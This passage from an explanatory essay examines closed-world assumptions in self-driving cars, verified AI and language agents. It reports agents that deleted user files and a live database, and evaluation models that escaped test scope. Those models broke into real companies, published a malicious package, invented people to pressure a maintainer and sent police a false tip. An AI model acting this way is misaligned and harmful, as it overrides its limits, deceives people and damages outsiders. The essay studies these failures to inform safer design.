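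Construction zones were a problem again in November, this time on Highway 101 in California. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported the state's order on 17 November. *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (Weaver, 2026) reported that the company had stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere by the next day. In ISO 21448's terms, this is a blunt way to deal with a known unsafe scenario, because taking freeways out of the domain removes the hazard but also every freeway trip that would have gone well.

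Weather is easier to forecast than roadworks, but forecasts don't always keep robotaxis within their limits. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco. According to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in The Machine Record's online register of incidents, Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. One car still blocked a flooded junction, another was disabled, and the company paused the service late that morning. A rule against driving on flooded roads is only useful if the car or its operators can tell that a road is about to flood while the car can still leave it.

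Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, notes that Waymo's data show its cars have significantly fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The article also summarises a CNN investigation that found other problems, such as disruption to emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. A restricted domain with constant repairs seems to be compatible with a good average record, but no one can list all the ways the cars might still fail.

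### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want more than a good record. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of powerful AI systems should have to supply a proof. The group includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and also Joseph Halpern, who had studied learners that are unaware of some of their own possible actions. Their framework has three parts:

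- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The world model may include uncertainty, so that it covers a whole set W of possible environments. If π is the system's policy, the verifier might prove that

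for every w in W, P(π violates the specification in w) ≤ ε

The proof is much stronger than a test result because it covers every situation the model can represent, including ones nobody thought to test. It also holds however clever or opaque the AI system is, provided the verifier can handle that system.

The world model's accuracy enters when someone applies the result outside the mathematics. Let δ be the probability that the real environment is not in W. Then the most that anyone can conclude is

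P(violation in reality) ≤ ε + δ

The proof makes ε, the chance of failure if the model is right, small, but it doesn't reduce δ, the chance that the model leaves out something important. If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the upper bound on the total chance of failure is still about 1%. Lifschitz's theorem about STRIPS had the same limit, since it showed that plans were sound if the operators matched the actions.

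A verifier could correctly prove that a car never hits a pedestrian, using a world model in which people step into the road only at marked crossings. That car could still have killed the woman in Tempe, who was crossing elsewhere.

The designers could widen the model so that anyone may step out anywhere, at a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second. To be safe in this model, the car must always be able to stop before anyone can reach its path. Suppose it reacts in half a second and then brakes at 7 m/s², the limit in Uber's software. From 45 mph, or 20 m/s, stopping takes 0.5 + 20/7 ≈ 3.4 seconds, and a walker covers about 5 metres in that time. The car may therefore drive at 45 mph only where nobody is within 5 metres of its path. If someone is standing one metre away, it has to slow to less than 3 mph, so it would barely move on a busy street.

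Designers can get the speed back by assuming that people on the pavement rarely step in front of cars. The guarantee then depends on how often people do so, which is a fact about people that no verifier can prove.

### What critics and supporters disagree about

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs are about symbols, and that proving strong claims about the physical world would require far better models and measurements than anyone has for systems as complicated as living bodies or societies. Dickson expects that proofs will at best cover rough approximations of what an AI system does in the world.

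Dalrymple and colleagues accept the premise, since they define the guarantee relative to the world model. They argue that an incomplete model can still be safe to rely on if it is conservative and makes its uncertainty explicit. They want models that people can inspect, and they rank an audited model well above one hidden inside a neural network. They also propose monitoring the system in use and switching to a simpler backup if observations contradict the world model.

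An advantage of a readable model is that people can inspect it. Anyone who read a model in which people cross only at crossings could have objected before the car drove anywhere, and Uber's own operators would have. Inspection works less well for things that no reader thinks of, and a model detailed enough to cover a city might be too long for anyone to read properly.

In the Cruise crash, a simple monitor in the car helped. When the trapped woman's body made a wheel slip, the software detected that the car was not moving as it should and stopped it, without identifying the cause. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A check can therefore catch a situation that the model has no description of, and later methods of detecting novelty build on that possibility. But the car was pulling over when the monitor stopped it, and pulling over was itself a fallback. A fallback also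 needs to suit the situation, and the designers choose it without knowing what the situation will be.

Proofs look most promising where the specification concerns the software's own behaviour. "If a collision is imminent, brake as hard as possible" can be specified without modelling how pedestrians behave, and a verifier would have rejected Uber's one-second delay for violating it. "After a collision, stay still until a person has checked" would have ruled out Cruise's manoeuvre. Such rules don't guarantee that nobody gets hurt, and somebody still has to think of them. Uber had chosen its delay to prevent false alarms, so someone would first have had to persuade the company that the rule was right.

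The larger ambition is still at the research stage. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024, with Dalrymple in charge. For an AI system that acts through software, the same approach would require a world model of the computers, accounts and people the system can reach. Developers often simplify that task by confining the system to a test environment that is meant to be sealed. δ then includes the chance that the seal fails.

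## What do language agents take for granted about their world?

Nobody writes operators or a list of states for a language agent. Its language model can read any file or web page, and it can discuss trolleys, caretakers and gas leaks even though no designer defined those words. Most of what remains fixed is in the *harness*, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and carries out its tool calls.

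### One step of the loop

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, define an agent as a function from its history of interaction to its next call. After t steps the history is

hₜ = ⟨ o₀, x₁, o₁, …, xₜ, oₜ ⟩

where o₀ is the opening instruction, each x is a call and each later o is the text that came back. Suppose an online shop's agent has to arrange the return of a lamp. One step goes like this:

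1. The harness sends the model the history, along with a list of tools such as find_order, return_item and finish. The list describes what each tool does and what inputs it needs.
2. The model writes a call, for instance find_order with the customer's order number.
3. The harness checks that the tool exists and that the inputs have the right form, then runs it.
4. The harness adds the call and its result to the history, and the next step begins.

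The loop ends when the model calls finish or uses up its allowance of steps.

A language agent can discuss situations its developers never anticipated, but it can act only through the fixed set of tools in its harness. If a customer writes that a lamp arrived with a wasps' nest in it, the model can respond sensibly, but without a tool for contacting the warehouse, it can only write that somebody should contact it. The harness also fixes what each tool reports. If return_item returns "done" both when the refund has gone through and when it is waiting for approval, the model cannot tell these cases apart, just as the parcel robot could not tell a blocked corridor from a clear one.

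An agent's instructions can also impose domain closure, with an exception for what the agent discovers. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a simulated house and nine types of command, such as opening a container or taking an object from it. The instructions limit the agent to the rooms, containers and objects that the task names or the agent finds, and include the line "Do not invent additional entities."

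The agent's history also serves as its model of the world, with a crude assumption that facts persist. A directory listing from step 3 is still there at step 40, even if the directory has since changed. STRIPS removed a formula when an action made it false, whereas harnesses commonly trim a long history by age. For example, the household agents in *From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) keep a record of their last ten actions and last three messages. The language model has to infer which of the older statements still hold.

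### How benchmarks close the world again

*WebArena* (2023) tests agents on copies of websites that work without an internet connection. Live sites block automated visitors and change without warning, which makes it unfair to compare agents tested at different times. *WebArena* has 812 tasks on five kinds of site, according to *SkillWeaver* (2025): a shop, a forum, a software development platform, a content management system and a map. In one task, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on a copy of Wikipedia, plan a route between them on the map, and write the route into a project's README file.

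*τ-bench* (2024) tests customer service. A database holds the orders, and the agent can read or change it only through tools while it talks to a simulated customer. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and *MUA-RL* (2025) notes that their designers worded each one so that only one outcome is correct. The score compares the database at the end with the database that the correct changes would have produced:

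success = 1 if D(final) = D(target) and the agent's messages contain the required text, otherwise 0

In one retail task, the agent succeeds only if it returns a particular item, sends the refund to a particular credit card, makes no other change, and tells the customer the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

This amounts to a strict persistence assumption. Every record that the correct solution leaves alone must be the same at the end, so an agent that causes any lasting side effect in the database fails the whole task. Unlike the penalties for side effects, this approach did not require the designers to list what matters. But it protects only against changes to the database. An agent that opened another customer's records unnecessarily would not be penalized, because reading changes no data. An agent that promised the customer a free lamp would also go unpenalized, provided it also gave the two figures.

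The comparison also ignores the steps the agent took. If the agent cancels the wrong order and then restores it exactly, the final database is still correct. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that this scoring overlooks efficiency and the quality of the conversation. τ-bench supports some further checks, but the main score leaves them out on most tasks.

Newer benchmarks model more of the world but still treat it as closed. τ²-bench adds a telecoms setting in which the customer can also use tools, so the agent is no longer the only one changing things. UI-TAU Bench, from *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), has 1,000 tasks in ten domains. The agent writes a small interface for the customer to fill in, and the score still requires an exact match with the final database. *WebAnything* (2026) describes software that builds working copies of real websites from their addresses, without anyone having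 to reconstruct each site by hand. The software can copy only behaviour it has observed, so a copy may differ from the original because the software made a mistake or because it didn't explore the site enough.

### Household tasks with the whole scene supplied

Recent models do very well when a task really is closed. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of chores such as heating an object and putting it away. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the complete scene in the planning language PDDL and a checker that reported errors in its plans. GPT-5.5 solved all 134 tasks, as did Fast Downward, a classical planner from 2006 that uses no language model. Two smaller models, using EvoPlan's own search method, solved 90.3% and 78.4%.

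The language model had an advantage when the goal and the action descriptions used different words for the same thing, such as "hot" and "heated". A classical planner treats these as unrelated symbols. In a version where the agent had to search for the objects, Fast Downward solved all 59 tasks whose goal words also appeared in the action descriptions, and none of the other 75. EvoPlan has a language model translate the goal's words once, before planning starts, which someone would previously have had to do by hand. It solved 98.5% of the 134 tasks.

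A model's knowledge of words can also mislead it. The older GPT-4o solved 34% of ordinary block-stacking problems without a checker. It solved none when misleading English words replaced the names of the actions and facts, although the logic was the same.

### Planning from observed facts or from guesses

Agents outside a benchmark rarely get a complete description of the scene. Huang and colleagues compared two ways of handling this in a game with nine rooms. The agent has to reach a coin and take it, knowing which room the coin is in but not how the rooms connect.

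A *conservative* agent uses only what it has been told or has observed. It usually cannot plan the whole route, so it plans as far as an unexplored room, looks around and plans again. An *aggressive* agent guesses the missing connections, plans all the way to the coin, and replans when a move fails. In some runs, the aggressive agents received ten accurate statistics, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of the problems.

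Across 100 problems, agents that wrote their own plans found the coin at least 99% of the time with either approach. The average costs per problem were very different:

| Model | Approach | Failed attempts | Calls to the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Flash | Conservative | 0.03 | 4.23 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | Aggressive | 3.10 | 4.09 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | Aggressive, with statistics | 1.47 | 2.47 |
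| Gemini-3-Flash | Conservative | 0.09 | 4.43 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Aggressive | 2.69 | 3.68 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Aggressive, with statistics | 1.51 | 2.51 |

With statistics, the aggressive DeepSeek agent saves 1.76 calls but has 1.44 more failures, so guessing is worthwhile only if a failure is less harmful than about 1.2 extra calls. Without statistics, a failure would have to be less harmful than a twentieth of a call for guessing to be worthwhile. A failed move in this game only produces an error message, so it is about as harmless as a failure can be.

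Huang and colleagues also tested agents that write a PDDL file and leave the planning to a classical planner. Because PDDL treats unlisted facts as false, a conservative agent's file often contains no route to the coin, and the agent has to set a nearer goal. An aggressive agent writes its guesses into the file, where nothing distinguishes them from observations.

The agents treated the statistics almost as facts. When Gemini-3-Flash had the statistics, its plans more often contradicted connections it already knew about (0.79 times per problem, compared with 0.47 without them). In some cases it put back a likely connection after observing that it was absent. Huang and colleagues calculated the statistics from the test problems, so they did not measure the effect of incorrect background information.

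### Acting without looking

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave agents access to every fact they needed and found that the agents seldom looked them up. Each of the 50 tasks has a hidden PDDL model, which checks every action, and a plain English description, which includes each action's requirements. The tasks include stacking blocks, assigning traffic to computer servers and moving patients between hospital beds. Some systems had to write a complete plan in advance. Others acted step by step, with separate tools for inspecting the situation and changing it, and their attempt ended if they tried a single action whose requirements were not met.

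The best system that planned in advance, GPT-4o with a prompt to reason first, solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%). The best step-by-step agent used the same model and solved 16 (40%). The environment cannot explain the difference, because an agent could make four inspection calls to obtain the full task, write the same plan, carry it out one action at a time, and still have calls left.

Agents inspected the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the attempts in which they acted at all, they never inspected it. About two thirds of the attempts at solvable tasks ended with an action whose requirements were not met. The lack of inspection does not explain why the agents did worse than systems that could not inspect anything. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan.

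A second copy of the model reviewed each action before the harness ran it, but this did not help. The copy could not inspect the state either, so it relied on the same history, and its objections used up all the allowed calls in 15% of attempts.

Ten of the 50 tasks were impossible, including one that required a truck in a city that had none. The systems recognised that these tasks were impossible in 32 of 360 attempts, about 9%. A benchmark with only solvable tasks would not reveal this weakness. The systems declared a solvable task impossible just once in 1,440 attempts.

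These results come from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and their smaller versions, which are well behind the models of late 2026. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without built-in extended reasoning and ran each combination once. The newer models that Huang and colleagues tested made almost no failed moves when instructed to rely only on observed facts, so agents can evidently be careful about what they have not seen, at least in a simple maze. It is harder to tell from these experiments whether current models are careful without such an instruction.

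### Does general knowledge solve the frame and qualification problems?

McCarthy and Hayes needed an extra premise to establish that looking up a telephone number does not make its owner leave home, but a language model assumes this without being given an axiom. It can also list dozens of things that might be wrong with a rowing boat, and it will not suggest checking the colour of the walls before moving a bomb. Models learned a good deal of this sense of what matters from text, so designers did not have to write it down, which Dennett and Fodor doubted they could ever do.

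Language models still apply their general knowledge unreliably, even in the narrow frame problem. When conservative agents that wrote PDDL files ran on DeepSeek-Flash, about 96% of their failures occurred because the file still gave the agent's old location after the agent had moved. STRIPS would have removed that entry mechanically, using a delete list. The model surely has the general knowledge that something that moves is no longer where it was, but it did not apply that knowledge every time it rewrote the file.

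The qualification problem has changed more, because a language model can keep listing conditions for as long as it is asked to. But Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' agents broke requirements that were written out for them, so a longer list would not have helped. Training text about boats also doesn't show whether a particular boat leaks. The agent has to choose the few conditions worth checking in its situation and check them.

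Seo and colleagues built a system for making that choice. They noticed that a language model's written reasoning about a household task is full of unstated assumptions, such as that a bathroom cabinet might contain something useful. Each assumption tends to support one possible action, and the model never compares them with one another. The system collects the assumptions into a tree. Each branching point asks whether an assumption is true, and each path ends in an action, which may be a message to a partner. The model then estimates three numbers for each path, and the system takes the action with the highest score:

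U(S, a) = L(S) · G(a) − λ C(a)

L is the probability that the path's assumptions S are all true, G is how much action a would help if they are, C is how much walking or talking the action requires, and λ is the weight given to C. Suppose the missing food is in the living room with probability 0.6, going there would help by 0.8 if it is, and C is 0.2 for the walk. With λ = 1, the score is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.28. If asking the partner scores 0.2, the agent goes to look.

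With GPT-4o mini, pairs of these agents finished household tasks in 43 steps on average, against 47 for the best of four rival systems and 60 to 64 for the others. They also sent fewer messages, 1.7 per task instead of 6 to 10. When Seo and colleagues removed either the tree or the scoring, the average rose to 47 steps. In a second test, the agents delivered 87.5% of the target objects, against 81.3% for the best rival. Both tests were small, with 10 and 24 episodes, and used small language models.

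The formula scores each path separately, so it can favor an action that is less likely to help. Suppose exploring helps in one scenario with probability 0.4, and asking the partner helps just as much in two others with probability 0.3 each. Ignoring costs, exploring wins by 0.4 to 0.3, although asking would help 60% of the time. Adding up the scores of paths that lead to the same action would correct this. A deeper limit is that the system builds new assumptions from things already mentioned in the task, the messages or the observations, so the tree probably won't include a locked door that none of them mentions.

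### Gemini's missing folder

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's summary of Gupta's report (*Incident 1178*), the agent's command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed, and its commands to move the files overwrote all but one of them.

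WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) covers the technical cause, which is a peculiarity of the Windows move command. If the destination folder does not exist, Windows treats its name as a new name for the file. With three files and a folder that was to be called "project", the result is:

| Command | If the folder exists | If it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
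| Move a | a is in the folder | a is now a file called "project" |
| Move b | b is in the folder | b is now called "project" and has replaced a |
| Move c | c is in the folder | c is now called "project" and has replaced b |

The action still ran without its precondition, but it had a different effect, and each command appeared to work. STRIPS's execution monitor would have caught the problem by checking that the folder existed before the first move. The agent could have made the same check with one directory listing.

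The model was at fault for relying on an effect it had not confirmed, but it is less clear how much the harness was to blame. The agent wrote in its final message that the folder command "likely failed silently", which is a guess about its own history. If the harness passed on no error, the model had none to notice. In a Hacker News discussion of the case, copied on frontpage, one anonymous user described coding tools that did not report to the model whether a command had failed, or that cut its output until it was useless. This is weak evidence about Gemini CLI, but a harness can mislead a model in these ways.

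The agent also wrote in its final message that security restrictions stopped it from searching outside the project folder, which points more directly to the harness. If that was accurate, the harness had let the agent send files to a place where it could not look for them.

Gupta considered paying for Claude, Anthropic's model, instead. Several people in the same discussion replied that Claude had deleted some of their files, in one case deleting a whole file when asked to remove a single function. They advised saving every version of a project and running agents where they can do little damage. One of them added that an agent can also delete the folder holding the saved versions, so at least one copy should be out of its reach.

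### Replit's production database

The same month, technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live company database, although he had told it to make no further changes. Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025) quotes the apology from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible".

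The model was at fault here because it acted against a relevant condition stated in the conversation. But the harness had also given the agent permission to delete live data while it was still developing the app, and that sentence in the conversation was the only safeguard. A language model's response to such a sentence depends on everything else in its history and can vary from one run to the next, whereas withholding the permission has the same effect every time.

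Replit mostly repaired the harness. Masad announced that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones, and that it was working on a mode that would let the agent discuss plans without changing anything. Such separation works even if the model forgets or disobeys an instruction, provided the barrier has no gaps. In 2026, agents in several test exercises turned out to be acting on real websites.

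## What happened when test exercises touched the real internet?

AI developers use exercises to measure how well their models can attack computers. In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine and retrieve secret information, called the flag. The designers choose every machine on the network, so the exercise is a closed formulation as long as nothing connects the network to the outside.

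In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached another company's systems. This led Anthropic to search the records of its own exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs. In six of them, across three incidents, Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records the first search had missed, which brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million records of tests and training and found nothing else as serious.

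### Told that the exercise was sealed

In all seven runs, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access. It did have access because of a misconfiguration, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises. None of the prompts stated which systems belonged to the exercise.

Anthropic published a detailed assessment on 9 September. The models had all received the same false statement, but they drew different conclusions from it:

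| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model concluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. | The company was real and was part of the exercise. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It decided to reach its target through PyPI, the public repository for Python software. | The internet it could see was a simulation. |
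| An internal research model | Its target machine shut down automatically partway through. | It was inside a sealed copy of the internet, and nearby machines were other contestants' targets. |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for giving up did not work. | A stranger's machine was part of the exercise. |

Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. The research model was the only one that stopped because it recognised a real company.

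These runs can be read as versions of one inference: *I was told the exercise is sealed, so whatever I reach belongs to it.* The wording is an interpretation and does not come from any of the models. Written out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. I can reach nothing outside the exercise.
2. I have reached this machine.
3. So this machine is part of the exercise.

The logic is valid, but the first premise was false. That premise is a kind of domain closure, because it limits what the model can encounter to what the exercise contains.

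A careful reasoner would allow some probability that the premise is wrong. Suppose a model assigns a 1% probability to a faulty seal, then encounters three independent signs that are each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds of a faulty seal rise from 1 to 99 to about 10 to 1. If the model had started at zero, the probability would have stayed at zero regardless of how many signs it encountered.

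The research model spent about 50,000 tokens (pieces of text) testing whether its internet was real, and concluded that it was a complete replica. Observations alone could not rule this out, because a perfect replica would look the same as the real internet. Deciding between the two also required judging, before any tests, whether somebody was more likely to have rebuilt the internet for an exercise or to have left a connection open.

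Opus 4.7's inference is weaker still. It had identified the website as live and belonging to a real company, so it had evidence that the statement about internet access was false. It kept the conclusion anyway because it could reach the site and the names matched. Anthropic later restarted the model from points within the run and questioned it. 89% of the time it said that the company was real, and 75% of the time it said that it had permission to attack. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

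### Open access with unstated limits

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident without the false statement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. The agents needed it to download tools, and AISI wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have.

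AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents went beyond the exercise, taking 19 actions in total against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs (3%).

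In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing harm and that preventing it had depended on someone being watchful.

AISI had not instructed the agents to leave outsiders alone, explaining that models with safety training had not clearly needed such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the exercise to solve the task. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs that included the instructions they needed.

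Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, called the result "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled filters. Those conditions explain why the agents could do harm, but not why Mythos 5 overstepped about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in the same test. The lower rate is uncertain, though, because it is based on a single run.

### The Philadelphia tip

The third case happened on 18 July 2026 and involved no hacking exercise. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

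Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's rules barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police said the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip was unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their reminder that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families".

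Here the inference would be that sending the form was allowed because it was not forbidden. This too is an interpretation, since Haiku may never have considered whether it was allowed.

Unlike the first inference, this one has the form of Reiter's rule, the strict closed world assumption. The record is a list of prohibitions, and "sending this form is forbidden" does not follow from it, so the rule treats that statement as false. This conclusion is reliable only if the list is complete, and nobody can list everything that an agent should not do on a random webpage. As with the stove recorded as "working" or "broken", the outcome depends on how the record is worded. If it had listed permitted actions instead, the same rule would have blocked the tip, because "sending this form is permitted" would not have followed either.

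Under the open world assumption, the form's status would be unknown, and the agent could skip it or ask. The agent also had enough information to decide without a rule about forms. A made-up murder tip can waste detectives' time, so a reasonable reader could count it as "destructive".

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, models got around a restriction to reach data that was available only for a fee or with an access token. Anthropic considered all of these cases much less serious than the break-ins. The cases involving restricted data are harder to explain by a missing rule, because a paywall is a sign that the owner has set a limit.

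### Was it a false belief?

In July, Anthropic described its own three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It said the models attacked real organisations because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the organisations were part of a simulation. The main evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they kept calling the internet a simulation.

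Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, saying it should not have used what the models had written to make such strong claims about what they believed. It now identified two faults in the models themselves. One was *biased reasoning*, reading evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is already doing. The other was *recklessness*, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

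Mythos 5's reasoning already looked odd in July. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, which was the correct year.

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the run separately. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly done so in about 1% of cases during the run. For the research model, which had at least debated the question, the figures were 66% when shown the results separately and 31% during the run. Both models could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about their situation during the run made them interpret it differently.

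In another test, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. Asked why it was proceeding at 5%, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. The plan would be unjustified at either probability. If breaking into a stranger's system is 1,000 times as bad as failing an exercise, even a 1% chance of doing so makes the expected harm ten times as bad as failing.

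### Changing what the models saw

Anthropic also edited the records of the runs and let the models continue from the edited point, to find out which evidence would have changed their behaviour.

| Model | Change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | It said that the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but went ahead about as often (roughly 45%). |
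| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the machine was on the public internet | It never continued by the same route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated one. |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | It used the company's system in 67% of reruns instead of 69%. |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
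| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |
| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | It backed off in 0% of reruns instead of 5.5%. |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real | It backed off in 100%. |

Opus 4.7's behavior comes closest to fitting the original explanation. It acted on a false belief, but the belief was that it had permission, and more evidence that the company was real didn't change what it did. It mostly stopped when it saw that it had no permission.

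That explanation fits Mythos 5 poorly. If the model had acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation, it should have become more cautious as that belief weakened, but it did not. It stopped only when the evidence could not be interpreted any other way.

In reruns from the moment the research model, the newest of the three, recognised that its target was real, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. The July account had hopefully noted that the model stopped by itself in the original run, but that outcome was probably lucky. The model stopped much more reliably when Anthropic changed the instructions to offer a penalty-free command for ending an impossible task. It then gave up every time within four steps of finding its target gone.

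Reminders also lost their effect quickly. In reruns, Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when it had just read the message, but in 40% when it had taken three more steps since reading it. One sentence at the start of a run of almost 1,900 steps might therefore have had little effect. A clear scope at the start could also have kept the model from forming its plan, but the reruns did not test this because they began with the plan already under way.

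That limitation applies to the edited records in general. They include the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may encourage it to continue. Anthropic also used language models to classify most of the results, and it trusts comparisons between conditions more than the individual percentages.

### Where the bias may have come from

Anthropic found no single cause but offered two partial ones. Many of its training tasks take place on imitation websites and applications, so a model in training is usually right to assume it is in a simulation. It may learn to assume the same whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that it was in a simulation.

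The other concerns tasks that cannot be solved, where only accepting failure is rewarded. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few such tasks and one without. Employees found the version without them more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers removing those tasks a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more of them averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, while the released model averaged about 4.1.

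### Replaying the incidents in simulation

Anthropic then built new exercises that ran on a simulated internet and could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

The improvement over Mythos 5 is large, but the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored only 21% and 22%, so the figures do not show steady progress across generations. A low score is also not very reassuring, since Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company in four runs. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised all the rates.

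The hardest problem with these results is that whenever a model did serious harm, it had written that at least part of its surroundings was fake, and this time it was right.

AISI ran its own replays and published them in October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often decided the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar faults, though less prominently. In the accompanying post, AISI (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

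This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an unambiguous statement stopped the model, but that statement was about a machine and appeared immediately before the decision. If reminders fade within three steps, a fact about a person given earlier in a long task might well have no effect. Neither set of experiments tested this explanation.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. By then Anthropic no longer treated Mythos 5's conduct mainly as an honest mistake. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the model's behaviour at AISI to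 be severe.

AISI's incident is also the best evidence against the July explanation. Nobody there had falsely told the agents that they were cut off from the internet, yet Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated. The false statement in Anthropic's exercises may have made that conclusion easier to reach, but it was not necessary. The operational failure still mattered, because none of Anthropic's four break-ins could have happened without an open connection, but what the models did once they could reach strangers was due to their own faults.

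Almost all of this evidence comes from the two organisations whose tests went wrong. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and records, and AISI also planned a METR review. METR appears to have published no findings from either by early December 2026. In October it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but this reviews a different document. It is based only on Anthropic's internal report of August, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

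### Realistic tests and sealed tests

After the Philadelphia case, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards would catch such behaviour. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building controls that let an agent reach only some parts of the internet.

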